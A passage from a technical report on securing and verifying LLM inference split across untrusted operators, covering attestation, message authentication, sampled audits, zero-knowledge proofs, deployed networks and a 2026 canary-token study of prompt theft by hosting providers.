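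Inference nodes can avoid most of the problem by running the same program. B's program reads its measurement from its own quote and expects C's to match. The network assigns the layers after start-up, and the program adds the assignment to the data that the quote's free field covers.

The approved program has to fill in that field itself, because the measurement no longer distinguishes between roles. Confidential AI encountered this problem in its own system, where two workloads on one machine have the same attestation even if they run different software. With the start-up measurement alone, either could have requested the other's secrets, so the company had to give each workload its own identity.

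The same program also gets different measurements on Intel and AMD processors, since the two measure virtual machines differently. The nodes could load a list of accepted measurements at start-up and include its hash in their quotes. The list is outside the measured program, so adding the program's measurement to it doesn't change that measurement, but the client has to check that the list is one it accepts.

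### What each activation message has to carry

Attested nodes still exchange data through host computers and networks that other people control. TLS and Noise detect altered, repeated or reordered messages within a single connection. But B and C may process many requests over one connection, and a client may resend stored activations over a different connection after a failure, so the nodes have to label each activation.

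| Field | Possible size | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 16 bytes | Moving an activation from one request to another |
| Token position | 4 bytes | Processing tokens in the wrong order |
| First and last layer completed | 2 bytes | Skipping or repeating layers |
| Counter | 8 bytes | Replaying an old message |
| Authentication tag | 16 bytes | Changing the activation or any other field |

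The tag is a short value that only somebody with the key can calculate:

tag = MAC(key, request, position, layers, counter, activation)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The five fields add 46 bytes to an activation of 16 KiB, or about 0.3%.

The request number guards against splicing, in which an attacker copies an encrypted activation from a victim's request as it travels from B to C and inserts it into their own request. If both requests use the same key and the message doesn't identify its request, C accepts the copied activation. The remaining nodes continue the calculation, and the attacker receives output based on the victim's text without decrypting the activation.

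The position and the counter are both needed because a client sometimes has to go back, for example to discard the last few tokens and generate them again. The position then repeats while the counter keeps rising. C should accept a message only if its counter is higher than the last one for that request, and it should go back to an earlier position only on an authenticated instruction. A node that restarts should request new keys, because otherwise its counter may start again and make old messages acceptable. Zhang and colleagues derive the traffic key from both the group key and the session number, so a message from an earlier session fails in a new one.

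Each pair of neighbours should have its own key. If all eight nodes share one key, any of them can create a message that appears to come from another. Even with separate keys, C can calculate the same tags as B, so a tag can't prove to an outsider which of them sent a message. Settling disputes therefore requires signatures.

Inside each node, the data needs similar protection between the processor and the GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes PipeLLM, a system that reduces the delay from encryption by predicting which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it while the GPU is still calculating.

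### When a node leaves in the middle of a request

Suppose C has to shut down after 900 tokens. Its replacement needs a key-value cache for the same ten layers. C can send its own cache, which takes up 40 KiB per token, or 37 MB in total. Alternatively, the client can resend C's inputs, as in Petals, which come to 15 MB. At 100 Mbit/s, the transfers take about 2.9 and 1.2 seconds. Resending the inputs also works if C has crashed, but the replacement has to run all 900 tokens through its layers to rebuild the cache.

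Sending the cache directly makes sense for planned shutdowns, especially of powerful nodes with fast connections. The closest existing model is the migration of confidential virtual machines. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel TDX moves such a machine between two computers. Small migration programs on the two computers set up an attested connection, and the destination proves its state before it receives any data. A policy can prevent a move to a computer with weaker protection.

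For a cache, the handover could go like this:

1. The client checks the replacement's quote and sends the other nodes its key.
2. C stops accepting activations for the request and records the last token position.
3. C sends the cache over an attested connection, labelled with the request, layers and position.
4. The replacement confirms the position, C deletes its copy, and B begins to send activations to the replacement.

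C must stop before it sends the cache. Otherwise, two nodes could continue the same request from the same point, and an attacker might feed them different tokens and compare the results. The client can prevent this by giving the neighbours new keys for the request. Nobody can verify from outside that C has deleted its cache, so the client can only rely on C's approved program to delete it. A compromised C may keep everything.

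### Checking again during a long connection

A quote describes a node at one moment, but a connection between two nodes may last for weeks. Mihalcea and colleagues want either side to be able to request new evidence at regular intervals or before an important operation. For inference nodes, such operations include accepting a new request and receiving a cache.

This shortens how long a change can go unnoticed, but there is always a gap between a check and the use of its result. If B checks C every ten minutes, C can change just after one check and still receive activations for almost ten minutes. Mihalcea and colleagues know of no system that can guarantee that a machine's configuration changes only in ways the other side accepts.

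B should also recheck C's old evidence when new information appears. If Intel revokes a certificate or a developer withdraws a program version, B can immediately compare the stored quote with the new list and disconnect if C is affected. This takes far less work than getting a new quote.

### Eight operators with eight policies

A company can update all its machines in one night, but eight operators will update theirs at different times. Suppose a new version of the common program comes out and each operator independently has a 50% chance of installing it by Wednesday. The chance that all eight nodes then run the same version is 2 × 0.5^8, or 0.8%. If nodes accept only their own version, the client has to assemble a chain from nodes that run the same one. MarbleRun, another system from Edgeless Systems, deliberately separates versions this way. An update produces a new signing certificate,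 and services from before the update can't communicate with the newer ones.

A network can accept both versions for a week, but this is dangerous if the old one has a serious flaw. Secret Network stopped registering new nodes on 5 October 2022, 57 days after the processor flaws affecting it became public. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* attributes such delays to slow updates from Intel and a complicated manual installation, which make companies choose between security and keeping their users connected. Routine updates could have a transition period, while urgent ones take effect at once, even though this temporarily shrinks the network.

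Operators may also disagree about which evidence to accept. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* describes a policy as a set of constraints, for example that a measurement must belong to a certain list. If each node checks the next, the client's policy applies only to A, and B may accept firmware that the client would reject. The client can avoid this by sending its policy with the request and having every node apply both that policy and its own operator's. Each node could also report the date of its revocation list, so the client can exclude nodes with old lists. The operators' machines may also produce evidence in different formats, since Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own.

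Having one policy for everyone is easier. In the system by Zhou and colleagues, the key service supplies keys only to nodes whose version is on an on-chain list. Several people may have to approve each addition to the list, which spreads the decision but takes it away from the individual operators. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes the extension of Apple's system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. Attestation for the most sensitive components relies on at least two independent vendors, but Apple alone decides which software its devices trust. Decentralised services have no established solution. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework* calls setting them up an unsolved problem and says each service has to decide who controls releases, configurations and permitted operators.

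Organisations can recognise each other's nodes without a common certificate authority. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, lets each organisation issue its own identities, such as `spiffe://university-x.example/node-c`. Other organisations can check node C's certificate once they have the university's root key, but the identity shows only which organisation vouches for C. If any two of eight organisations may become neighbours, 28 pairs have to exchange root keys.

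The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing standards for programs that identify themselves across different systems. In March 2025, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura told the group in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* that how to combine its identities with attestation was still an open question. As with a peer ID, B should accept C's name only if C's quote is tied to the same connection.

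### Why more operators improve integrity but weaken confidentiality

The Ritual engineer points out in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that adding operators involves the same trade-off as adding countries. If several operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result, but any of them can leak the data.

Merely splitting a model among more operators doesn't improve integrity, because one false activation can spoil the whole answer. The improvement comes from having different operators run the same layers and comparing their outputs. Suppose no operator runs more than one node, each independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, and dishonest operators always agree on the same false output. With *r* copies of each of the eight groups of layers, the chances are

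undetected false result possible: 1 − (1 − 0.05^r)^8

prompt exposed: 1 − 0.95^(8r)

| Copies of each group | Operators | Undetected false result possible | Prompt exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 16 | 2% | 56% |
| 3 | 24 | 0.1% | 71% |

The second copy makes an undetected false result much less likely but raises the risk of a leak by two thirds. Attestation can lower the 5%, but adding operators still raises the risk of a leak.

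Secret sharing avoids this conflict because no machine receives the whole secret, so adding machines and raising the threshold makes theft harder. Secure multi-party computation would protect activations in the same way if it were fast enough.

A network could instead have nodes already in the chain recalculate each other's layers. To check B, C would need B's layers (another 17.5 GB of parameters), a second cache and a copy of B's input. The chain would be slower, but the user's data would reach eight operators instead of 16.

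## Checking and penalising a node's computation afterwards

Attestation excludes most home PCs, because they lack the hardware for it. To include them, a network can instead let nodes work unsupervised, keep signed records of their work, recalculate a small sample of it and penalise nodes that cheat. Having a second node repeat every calculation doubles the work, but checking a sample can add very little.

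### Signed evidence

Wang and colleagues describe such a network in their framework for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Inference (ODSI). They published it in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months, and it expired on 3 September. For node C, the procedure looks roughly like this:

1. C locks up a deposit.
2. Before C reveals a result, it signs an execution commitment, which names the input, the layers and the deadline.
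3. C runs its layers and signs the output.
4. For especially important steps, other nodes do the same calculation and the network compares the results.
5. A slower process, separate from the inference, examines the signed records. It then pays C or takes some or all of the deposit.

The signatures make it possible to identify which node caused an error. Suppose B sends its output to C, and C sends a wrong activation to D. B has signed a hash of what it sent, and C has signed a hash of what it received. Without these signatures, B and C could blame each other. If the two hashes match and C's output does not follow from that input, C is at fault. If it does follow, the error happened earlier in the chain.

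A node can also lose its deposit for missing a deadline. This discourages operators from accepting more work than they can handle, but it could penalise an honest node whose internet connection fails or is attacked.

The comparison in step 4 can expose an error while the token is still being generated, in time to replace the result. Otherwise, the error may be found only after the user has read the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore promise "bounded risk" rather than complete prevention. They also don't assume that activations stay confidential unless another mechanism protects them. The framework doesn't specify how to decide that an output is wrong, which is difficult when honest nodes have different hardware.

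### Why honest nodes get different results

Two honest nodes can get slightly different activations from the same input because their GPUs round intermediate results and may add numbers in a different order. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs usually add at higher precision, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

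To compare such results, the checker should run the delivered text through the model and test whether the activations are close enough to the node's. Comparing cryptographic hashes doesn't work, because the smallest difference in the results changes the hash completely. Generating the answer a second time doesn't work well either. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the two texts diverge from there.

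### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, propose a fingerprint based on the largest numbers in an activation, which rounding affects least:

1. Every 32 tokens, the node picks the 128 largest values from the last layer's output.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each made up of a value and its position in the activation. The fingerprint consists of the polynomial's 128 coefficients and one other number, 258 bytes in total. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing the full activations for 32 tokens would take 262 KB.
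3. The checker runs the text through the model and finds its own 128 largest values.
4. It inserts their positions into the polynomial to get the node's values, then compares the two sets.

A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The checker rejects the result if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

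The team tested this on three models with 400 prompts and 512 new tokens per prompt. Across A100 and RTX 4090 graphics cards, honest results differed in at most 20 exponents. Using different programs for the attention step raised that maximum to 28. When the node secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as always to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. When it used a different model, at least 125 differed. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but the team set the limits using the same error statistics, so new hardware could produce false alarms.

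The method has trouble with changes that resemble rounding. Ong and colleagues could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation only by a small margin, and the distinction may be unreliable unless both sides use the same hardware and software. They did not test compressed key-value caches, and they expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be hard to detect. A malicious user might also search for prompts that make honest nodes fail the check.

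A cheating node can also have a small model write the answer, then run the finished text through the large model once. The fingerprint is then genuine, even though the large model might have written a different answer.

When a model is split across several nodes, only the last node has the activation that TOPLOC checks. A mismatch shows that something went wrong in the chain but not where. Each node could fingerprint its own output, but somebody would first have to measure how much results from honest nodes differ at each depth in the model.

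### Re-running a finished answer

Checking an answer takes much less time than generating it. To generate text, node C must read its 35 GB of weights from GPU memory for every token, which adds up to 4.5 TB for 128 tokens. A checker already has the text and can process all the tokens together, so it reads the weights about once.

VeriLLM uses this to check a model that is split across nodes. It comes from a separate group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, some of whom also worked on Parallax. For each group of layers, several nodes hold the same weights:

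1. A scheduler randomly picks one node as the worker and several others as verifiers. The random numbers come with a proof that the scheduler did not choose them.
2. The worker signs the root of a hash tree over each output. The scheduler stores the output and forwards it to the next worker.
3. When the answer is complete, the scheduler sends the verifiers the recorded inputs for their layers. Each verifier recalculates the outputs and publishes a root of its own.
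4. The verifiers then receive the worker's outputs, compare them with their own and submit a sealed verdict.
5. The scheduler draws random positions in the output. The verifiers open their verdicts and reveal their values at those positions, and a program on a blockchain checks the values.

The last step catches verifiers who approve everything without doing the work. They can't copy the worker's values, because they must publish their own root before seeing those values. For the last group of layers, the verifiers also check that the model would have picked the delivered token, which makes it harder to pass off a small model's text as the output of the agreed model.

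The team says verification takes about 1% as much compute as inference. In its measurements, however, a verifier took 33 milliseconds to check an answer that took 1,278 milliseconds to generate, or 2.6% as long. Each additional verifier uses more GPU time. The saving relative to generation is probably smaller on a busy node, because a GPU that generates text for many users at once already shares each reading of the weights among them.

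The test ran a 7-billion-parameter model on ten machines, a mixture of NVIDIA cards and Apple computers on a fast local network. With the chosen limits, VeriLLM detected 99.85% of the simulated attacks but also rejected 1.9% of honest results. Stricter limits on how many exponents may differ raised detection to 99.97% and the rejection of honest results to 5.2%.

Recording one check on Optimism, a cheap blockchain, costs $0.0032. BeeNet, a live inference network, charges $0.08 per million tokens, or about $0.00001 for a 128-token answer. The blockchain fee would be about 300 times the price of the answer, so a network with such prices could record only a small sample of its checks.

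A majority vote by a panel of verifiers decides whether the worker gets paid. If 30% of all verifiers are dishonest and work together, they hold the majority on 22% of three-member panels. A worker who loses can appeal once to a larger panel. In the team's example, a successful appeal turns a loss of 2 units into a reward of 6, while a failed one raises the loss to 10. Appealing is therefore worthwhile only if the worker has a better than even chance of winning. An honest worker has that chance as long as most verifiers are honest.

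According to the team's formula, the appeal panel in this example needs at least 58 verifiers to make its decision 99% reliable, and all of them need the activations. Verifiers may challenge a dishonest panel that has accepted a false result, but nobody in this example gets a reward for doing so.

Gaia's validators send every node the same questions and look for nodes whose answers differ from the rest, so they don't need to re-run any computation. Yuan and colleagues asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The models' average answers were clearly further apart than repeated answers from the same model. But a node that recognises the test questions can use the right model for those and a different one for everything else. The experiment also did not include compressed versions of the same model.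 Gaia's governing organisation must also approve validators.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A node can use a cryptographic proof to show that its answer is correct without anybody repeating the calculation. The node commits to the weights and intermediate values with hashes, and expresses each step as an equation between whole numbers. A false calculation is then almost certain to fail random tests. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so a company can use one to prove which model it used without publishing the weights.

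Until recently, generating such proofs was far too slow. According to Ong and colleagues, the 2024 system zkLLM took 986 seconds per token to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken 23 days. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

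By November, proofs of a large model's output had become feasible. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on one server GPU for 6.4 cents per request. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from ordinary, unmodified serving software, but has so far reported a complete timing only for a very small model.

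| System | Parameters | Time to generate a proof | Proof size | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | Reveals some values from the calculation |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 16 billion per token | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Hides the weights |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MiB | Part of the security proof still open |

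FlashProve's default proof covers only the single most likely next token after a given text. Solberg's proof covers the whole answer, including where it stops, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

These proofs still take much longer than the inference itself. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times, but for requests with a very long prompt and only 16 new tokens. Proving time depends almost entirely on the total length of the prompt and output. If 1,000 of a request's 4,096 tokens were new, generating them one by one would take about 39 seconds, and the proof would take only about 2.4 times as long.

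The proofs also require exact arithmetic, so the node must run a whole-number version of the model. Solberg's version picks the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test on Wikipedia text. On two standard benchmarks, similar versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. Many home PCs could not produce these proofs, because Sable needs about 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of ordinary memory even for 4,096 tokens.

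For a split model, C would have to prove only its own layers' computation. *NanoZK* (2026) describes separate proofs for the parts of each layer, each smaller than 4 KB, but its experiments on complete layers used at most 128 numbers per token, compared with 8,192 in Apertus 70B.

A network could also require proofs for a random sample of requests. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the inference and the network requires one for every 1,000 requests, total computation rises by 5%. This check would almost never accuse an honest node, which is very important when nodes are penalised for failing it.

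### How many checks are enough

Lin and Zhang calculate how often a network has to check its nodes to make cheating unprofitable. In their Open Inference Market, each node runs a complete model, but the same reasoning applies to a node that runs only a few layers. The market holds back each payment for several days. If a check catches a node cheating during that time, the node loses its deposit and all its pending payments.

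The market chooses which jobs to check after the results are in, so that nodes can't limit correct computation to the jobs they expect to be checked. It chooses by combining a hash of the signed receipt with a public random number generated after the node delivers its work. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the market's operator can't secretly exempt a friend or target a rival.

Let *g* be what a node gains by cheating on one job, *p* the probability of a check, *d* the probability that a check detects the cheating, *B* the deposit and *E* the payments held back. A cheat gains *g* but loses *B* + *E* with probability *pd*. On average, cheating does not pay if

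p · d · (B + E) ≥ g

If a node does λ jobs per day for a payment of *r* each, and the market holds payments for *W* days, then *E* = rλW. As long as honest work is profitable, the cost a cheat can save is less than the payment, so *g* = *r* is a cautious assumption. Without a deposit, the condition becomes

p ≥ 1 / (dλW)

and the number of checks per day is

pλ ≥ 1 / (dW)

The minimum number of checks per day doesn't depend on how many jobs a node does, because a busier node also has more money at stake. With a detection rate of 90% and a seven-day wait, the minimum is 1 / (0.9 × 7) = 0.16 checks per day. Lin and Zhang double this for safety to 0.32, or about one check every three days. For a node with 2,000 jobs per day, that means checking one job in 6,300. The node has 14,000 payments at stake, so if it cheats on one job, it loses two payments on average and gains at most one.

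### What false accusations cost

An honest node can lose its earnings too, if a check wrongly reports cheating. Let *f* be the probability of such a false flag, and ε the share of income that honest operators are willing to lose this way. They lose *pfE* per job on average, so they will stay only if

p · f · E ≤ ε · r

This sets an upper limit on *p*, while deterrence sets a lower one. With *g* = *r* and no deposit, both can hold only if

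f / d ≤ ε

If operators tolerate a 1% loss and checks detect 90% of cheating, false flags must not exceed 0.9%. Waiting longer before paying doesn't help, because it increases the loss for honest and dishonest nodes alike. The 0.9% limit leaves no room for the safety margin. Doubling the checks would double honest nodes' losses, so false flags would have to stay below 0.45%.

VeriLLM's 1.9% is too high for this scheme, despite its excellent detection rate. Appeals would reduce wrongful penalties, and so would Lin and Zhang's suggestion of letting checkers abstain in doubtful cases. TOPLOC would meet the limit if it also made no mistakes on hardware its developers did not test. Requiring the same type of GPU for the original computation and the check would also help, but a network that relies on whatever hardware people own can't always arrange this.

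### Where the calculation can fail

The rule assumes that nodes cheat only to save money. An operator might also want to change what the model writes, for instance to recommend a product. If one false answer is worth 1,000 payments to somebody, the network needs 1,000 times as many checks, or about 320 per node per day, and the permitted rate of false flags falls by a factor of 1,000.

Verdicts have to come quickly, because a node that has already risked everything can keep cheating until the first one arrives. Lin and Zhang require only that verdicts arrive before the market releases the payments. Suppose verdicts take a week and the node from the example cheats on all 14,000 jobs in that time. It gains up to 14,000 payments. It has an 86% chance of being caught by at least one check, so it loses about 12,100 payments on average and still profits. If verdicts take a day, it gains at most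 2,000 payments and loses about 3,500 on average, so cheating is no longer profitable.

The checkers must be independent of the nodes they check. If half the checkers secretly work with cheating nodes, the detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, and the network needs twice as many checks. An operator who poses as many nodes may end up checking their own work. Lin and Zhang suggest using several independent checkers, which costs more and shows the data to more people.

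Somebody also has to hold the money and take it away when a node cheats. In the Open Inference Market, one company can do this at first, and also assign jobs, keep records and judge results. Lin and Zhang want to hand these tasks to others step by step. Until then, nodes depend on a central authority, which could wrongly accuse a node to avoid paying it. VeriLLM leaves payments to a program on a blockchain, but that program relies on the verifiers' verdicts, so it depends on most verifiers being honest.

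### Why copying goes unpunished

A node that copies a prompt still returns correct results, so *d* in Lin and Zhang's rule is zero for copying. The expected penalty is therefore also zero, however many checks the network makes and however large the deposit is, and even a small income from selling prompts makes copying profitable.

Checking can also expose the data to more people. VeriLLM's scheduler stores all the activations and sends them to the verifiers, and the verifiers for the first group of layers receive the complete text. In the Open Inference Market, the service must keep the input of any job it wants to check until the dispute period ends. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the data from the checker, but C still needs the activations to do the calculation and generate the proof.

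If a user's prompt leaks, it may be impossible to tell which node leaked it, because every node in the chain could have reconstructed most of it. The network can repeat a wrong calculation and refund the price, but even if the node that leaked a prompt confessed, it would not help the user much, because taking the node's deposit does not delete its copy.

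## What running networks verify

Networks in use today make only some of these checks, and those that split a model between operators make the fewest. Nodes in Petals and Parallax prove which keys they hold, but neither network uses remote attestation, so a client has no evidence of what program a node runs.

Four other systems give each request to a single node with a complete model. BeeNet is the live, early version of Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market. Atoma is a blockchain-based network that Lee and colleagues described in October 2024, and it may work differently today. Phala sells inference on servers with TEEs and builds on Zhou and colleagues' dstack software. Darkbloom, from Eigen Labs, sends requests to privately owned Apple computers.

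| System | Who admits nodes | What is attested | Who checks it | Custody endorsed? | Computation audited? | Who could still read prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals (split model) | Nobody | Nothing | – | No | Not routinely | Every node in the chain |
| Parallax (split model) | Whoever runs the scheduler | Nothing | – | No | Only in a separate experiment, VeriLLM | Every node in the chain |
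| BeeNet | The gateway, after test jobs | Nothing yet | – | No | Yes, a random sample | The node, the service and its auditors |
| Atoma (2024 design) | A program on a blockchain | Processor and GPU, for private requests | The user or a service on the blockchain | No | Yes, by consensus among nodes | An operator with a forged quote |
| Phala | Phala | Processor and GPU | The customer or a gateway | A list of approved machines can take its place | No, it relies on attestation | Anyone who gets into a server that bypasses the TEE |
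| Darkbloom | Eigen Labs' coordinator | A key in Apple's hardware and the state of macOS | The coordinator, and users who check the certificates | No, owners keep their Macs | No, but the Mac signs its answers | Anyone who defeats macOS, and possibly the coordinator |

Petals and Parallax probably don't attest their nodes because they are meant to use gaming cards and other idle machines, which have no TEE. An operator with two confidential 80 GB GPUs can hold all of Apertus 70B, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, and has little reason to share the work with strangers. Owners of such servers would need each other only for much larger models, such as Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which takes up 5.6 TB. The methods for verifying a whole chain therefore remain untested in both networks.

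Using a single node also means fewer machines can leak a prompt. If an attacker runs 10% of the nodes and the client picks at random, the attacker sees 10% of requests, compared with 34% for a chain of four nodes.

Running networks verify custody, meaning who physically holds a machine, least well. Ordinary attestation quotes from Google's cloud don't show that a machine is in Google's building. *Confidential Space*, a managed Google service, provides signed statements that can serve as an endorsement, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. However, it runs only containers (packaged programs), not complete virtual machines of the customer's choice.

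### BeeNet and Atoma

In Lin and Zhang's design, the gateway gives a new machine questions with known answers and tests whether it recovers from a lost connection. Before each job, the gateway signs a record of the model's hash, the software versions, the price and a hash of the input. Both sides keep a copy, so the gateway can't later claim that it ordered something else.

None of this hides the prompt from the node, but Lin and Zhang want to add a confidential tier when TEEs are more mature.

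BeeNet's prices may also give some operators a motive to cheat. An operator earns 5.6 cents per million output tokens. In Lin and Zhang's example, a 350-watt card that serves one user at a time uses 7.8 cents of electricity to produce them, so the operator loses 2.2 cents. If the card serves several users at once and reaches 400 tokens per second, the electricity costs 1.9 cents. The calculation of how many audits are needed to deter cheating assumes that honest work is profitable, which isn't true for an operator with too few requests.

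Atoma's design lets any operator register and sends private requests only to nodes with TEEs. Web browsers can't check attestation when they open a connection, so Lee and colleagues have users install a small local web application to check it. This also lets the user cheat by waiting until the node has started work and then reporting that attestation failed, so the user must report the result to the blockchain program before the node begins.

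In a second version, a service on the blockchain checks the quote and the network publishes the node's key, so users need no extra software. Neither version shows who has the machine. Lee and colleagues wrote a year before the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks. An operator with an extracted Intel key could now register a TEE that doesn't exist.

### How Darkbloom verifies home computers

Macs have neither TDX nor SEV-SNP, so Darkbloom relies on Apple's security hardware and on macOS. Apple's chips contain the Secure Enclave, a small separate processor that can create a private key and use it without revealing it to the rest of the computer. Going by Eigen Labs' *Cost-efficient private AI inference*, a request works roughly like this:

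1. The Mac generates a key pair in its secure hardware.
2. A chain of certificates leads from that key to Apple's root key, which shows that the key belongs to genuine Apple hardware.
3. The coordinator, a central server, picks a Mac and forwards the request, encrypted so that only this Mac's key can open it.
4. The Mac decrypts the request and runs the model in a process that macOS shields from the computer's owner.
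5. The Mac signs the answer, and the user can check the signature and the certificates.

A thief can't copy such a key from a backup the way they could copy a Petals identity file. These keys also make Sybil attacks more expensive if the coordinator accepts only one node per device.

The main difference from a server TEE is in step 4, where the operating system, rather than encrypted memory, has to keep the owner out. Darkbloom requires System Integrity Protection, a macOS feature that stops even an administrator from changing system files or inspecting protected processes. Apple also signs the disk volume that contains macOS, so any change to it can be detected. The inference program blocks debuggers, offers no command line and uses macOS's virtualisation functions to separate its memory from other programs.

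The program also hashes its own file, but this check is useful only if macOS prevents the owner from running a modified program with an accepted key. The owner can turn off System Integrity Protection by restarting the Mac in recovery mode. Restarting ends any request in progress, but after each restart the network has to confirm the setting again through something the owner can't alter.

A serious flaw in the macOS kernel could let a Mac's owner read every prompt the machine processes. With TDX, a flaw in the host's operating system is not enough to expose the prompts. The interposers used in the 2025 physical attacks would not fit a Mac, because Apple mounts the memory in the same package as the processor. But an attacker who found another way to tap the memory could read prompts directly, without first stealing a key.

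According to Darkbloom's diagram, "every path inward is eliminated". Eigen Labs' more cautious promise elsewhere, to remove the "practical software paths" to the data, fits the design better.

Eigen Labs tells developers to keep their existing OpenAI programming library and change only the web address. Such a library normally encrypts a request only as far as the server at that address, in this case Darkbloom's. That server can read the prompt unless other software on the user's computer first encrypts it for a particular Mac. Eigen Labs says requests leave the app encrypted and the coordinator can't read them, so users should find out which software does this encryption. That software must also check the certificates, because otherwise the coordinator could supply its own key.

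Darkbloom shows that a network can use attestation and still include some home computers. Owners can join with an ordinary Mac, and attested machines that stay online at least 90% of the time earn a base reward of $10 to $40 a month, depending on how much memory they have. However, the network depends on Apple for the chip, the certificates and the operating system, and on Eigen Labs to match users with Macs.

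### Secrets planted in prompts

Copying a prompt leaves no trace in the answer, but it can be detected if someone acts on the copy. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports how the security company Dragos used this method to test AI services from July to November 2026. Dragos planted traps, called canary tokens, in two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud. Nobody could learn a key without reading its prompt, so each use of a key revealed which prompt had leaked.

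The campaign found intruders at three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the researchers sent about 200 Amazon keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, with each key in a single request. The intruder stole every request from those periods, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the intruder was probably copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. A single attacker seems to have broken into two of the three companies.

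Other leaks did not require a break-in. On one marketplace for AI inference, sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected the prompts. They appeared to be individuals with home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to servers with them. Clients that always choose the cheapest node expose themselves to this kind of attack. The researchers also found that a router, a service that passes requests on to providers, sent some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers.

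A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. It opened links from about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to prevent storage. The lab's scraper also opened links from prompts sent to American companies that resell its models. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

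OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many providers, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models). *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints and that OpenRouter withdrew the label from others as a precaution. OpenRouter itself was not breached.

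By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, cites a post on X and says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. They may not be the three companies where Dragos found intruders, because OpenRouter was also acting on evidence of broken data policies. It links to public notices from Phala, Together and Novita. Together's notice is about leaked prompts from June and July, and Novita's is about requests to the developer MiniMax.

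Planted secrets let a network detect copying, which audits of the computation can't do. But when a model is split across a chain of nodes, a stolen key at first implicates every node in the chain. Suppose each of four groups of layers has ten nodes, one of the 40 nodes steals keys, and the client picks its chains at random. The first stolen key leaves four suspects. When a second key leaks from another chain, each of the three innocent suspects has a 10% chance of having been in that chain too, so the chance that at least one of them remains a suspect is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. After a third leak, it is 1 − 0.99³, or 3%.

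This trap detects theft only when someone tries the stolen keys. It won't catch an operator who just stores the prompts, or who sells them to somebody who never tries the keys.

### How prompts leaked from a TEE provider

Phala runs only TEE-based inference, so its apparent removal raised the question of whether its TEEs had failed. Miller writes that they had not, because the breached server ran in a developer mode that bypassed their protection. The attacker also had to break into a system outside the TEE, identified in Phala's incident report as its monitoring dashboard. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic at Phala passed through software in a bypass mode.

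This explains how the attacker could read prompts. The reports on the Dragos campaign do not match Phala to any of the three breaches, so the late-October thefts may have happened there or at another company. They also don't show whether the attacker who broke into two providers was the one who broke into Phala. As a result of the breach, Phala received no tokens from OpenRouter after 11 November. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion a day, most of its traffic.

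A client that checks for a valid quote can detect a server in bypass mode if the server can't produce one or if the measurement covers the bypass setting. Someone who uses a TEE provider through an ordinary gateway connects to the gateway, so their own software may never see a quote. In that case, the quote is checked only if the gateway does it.

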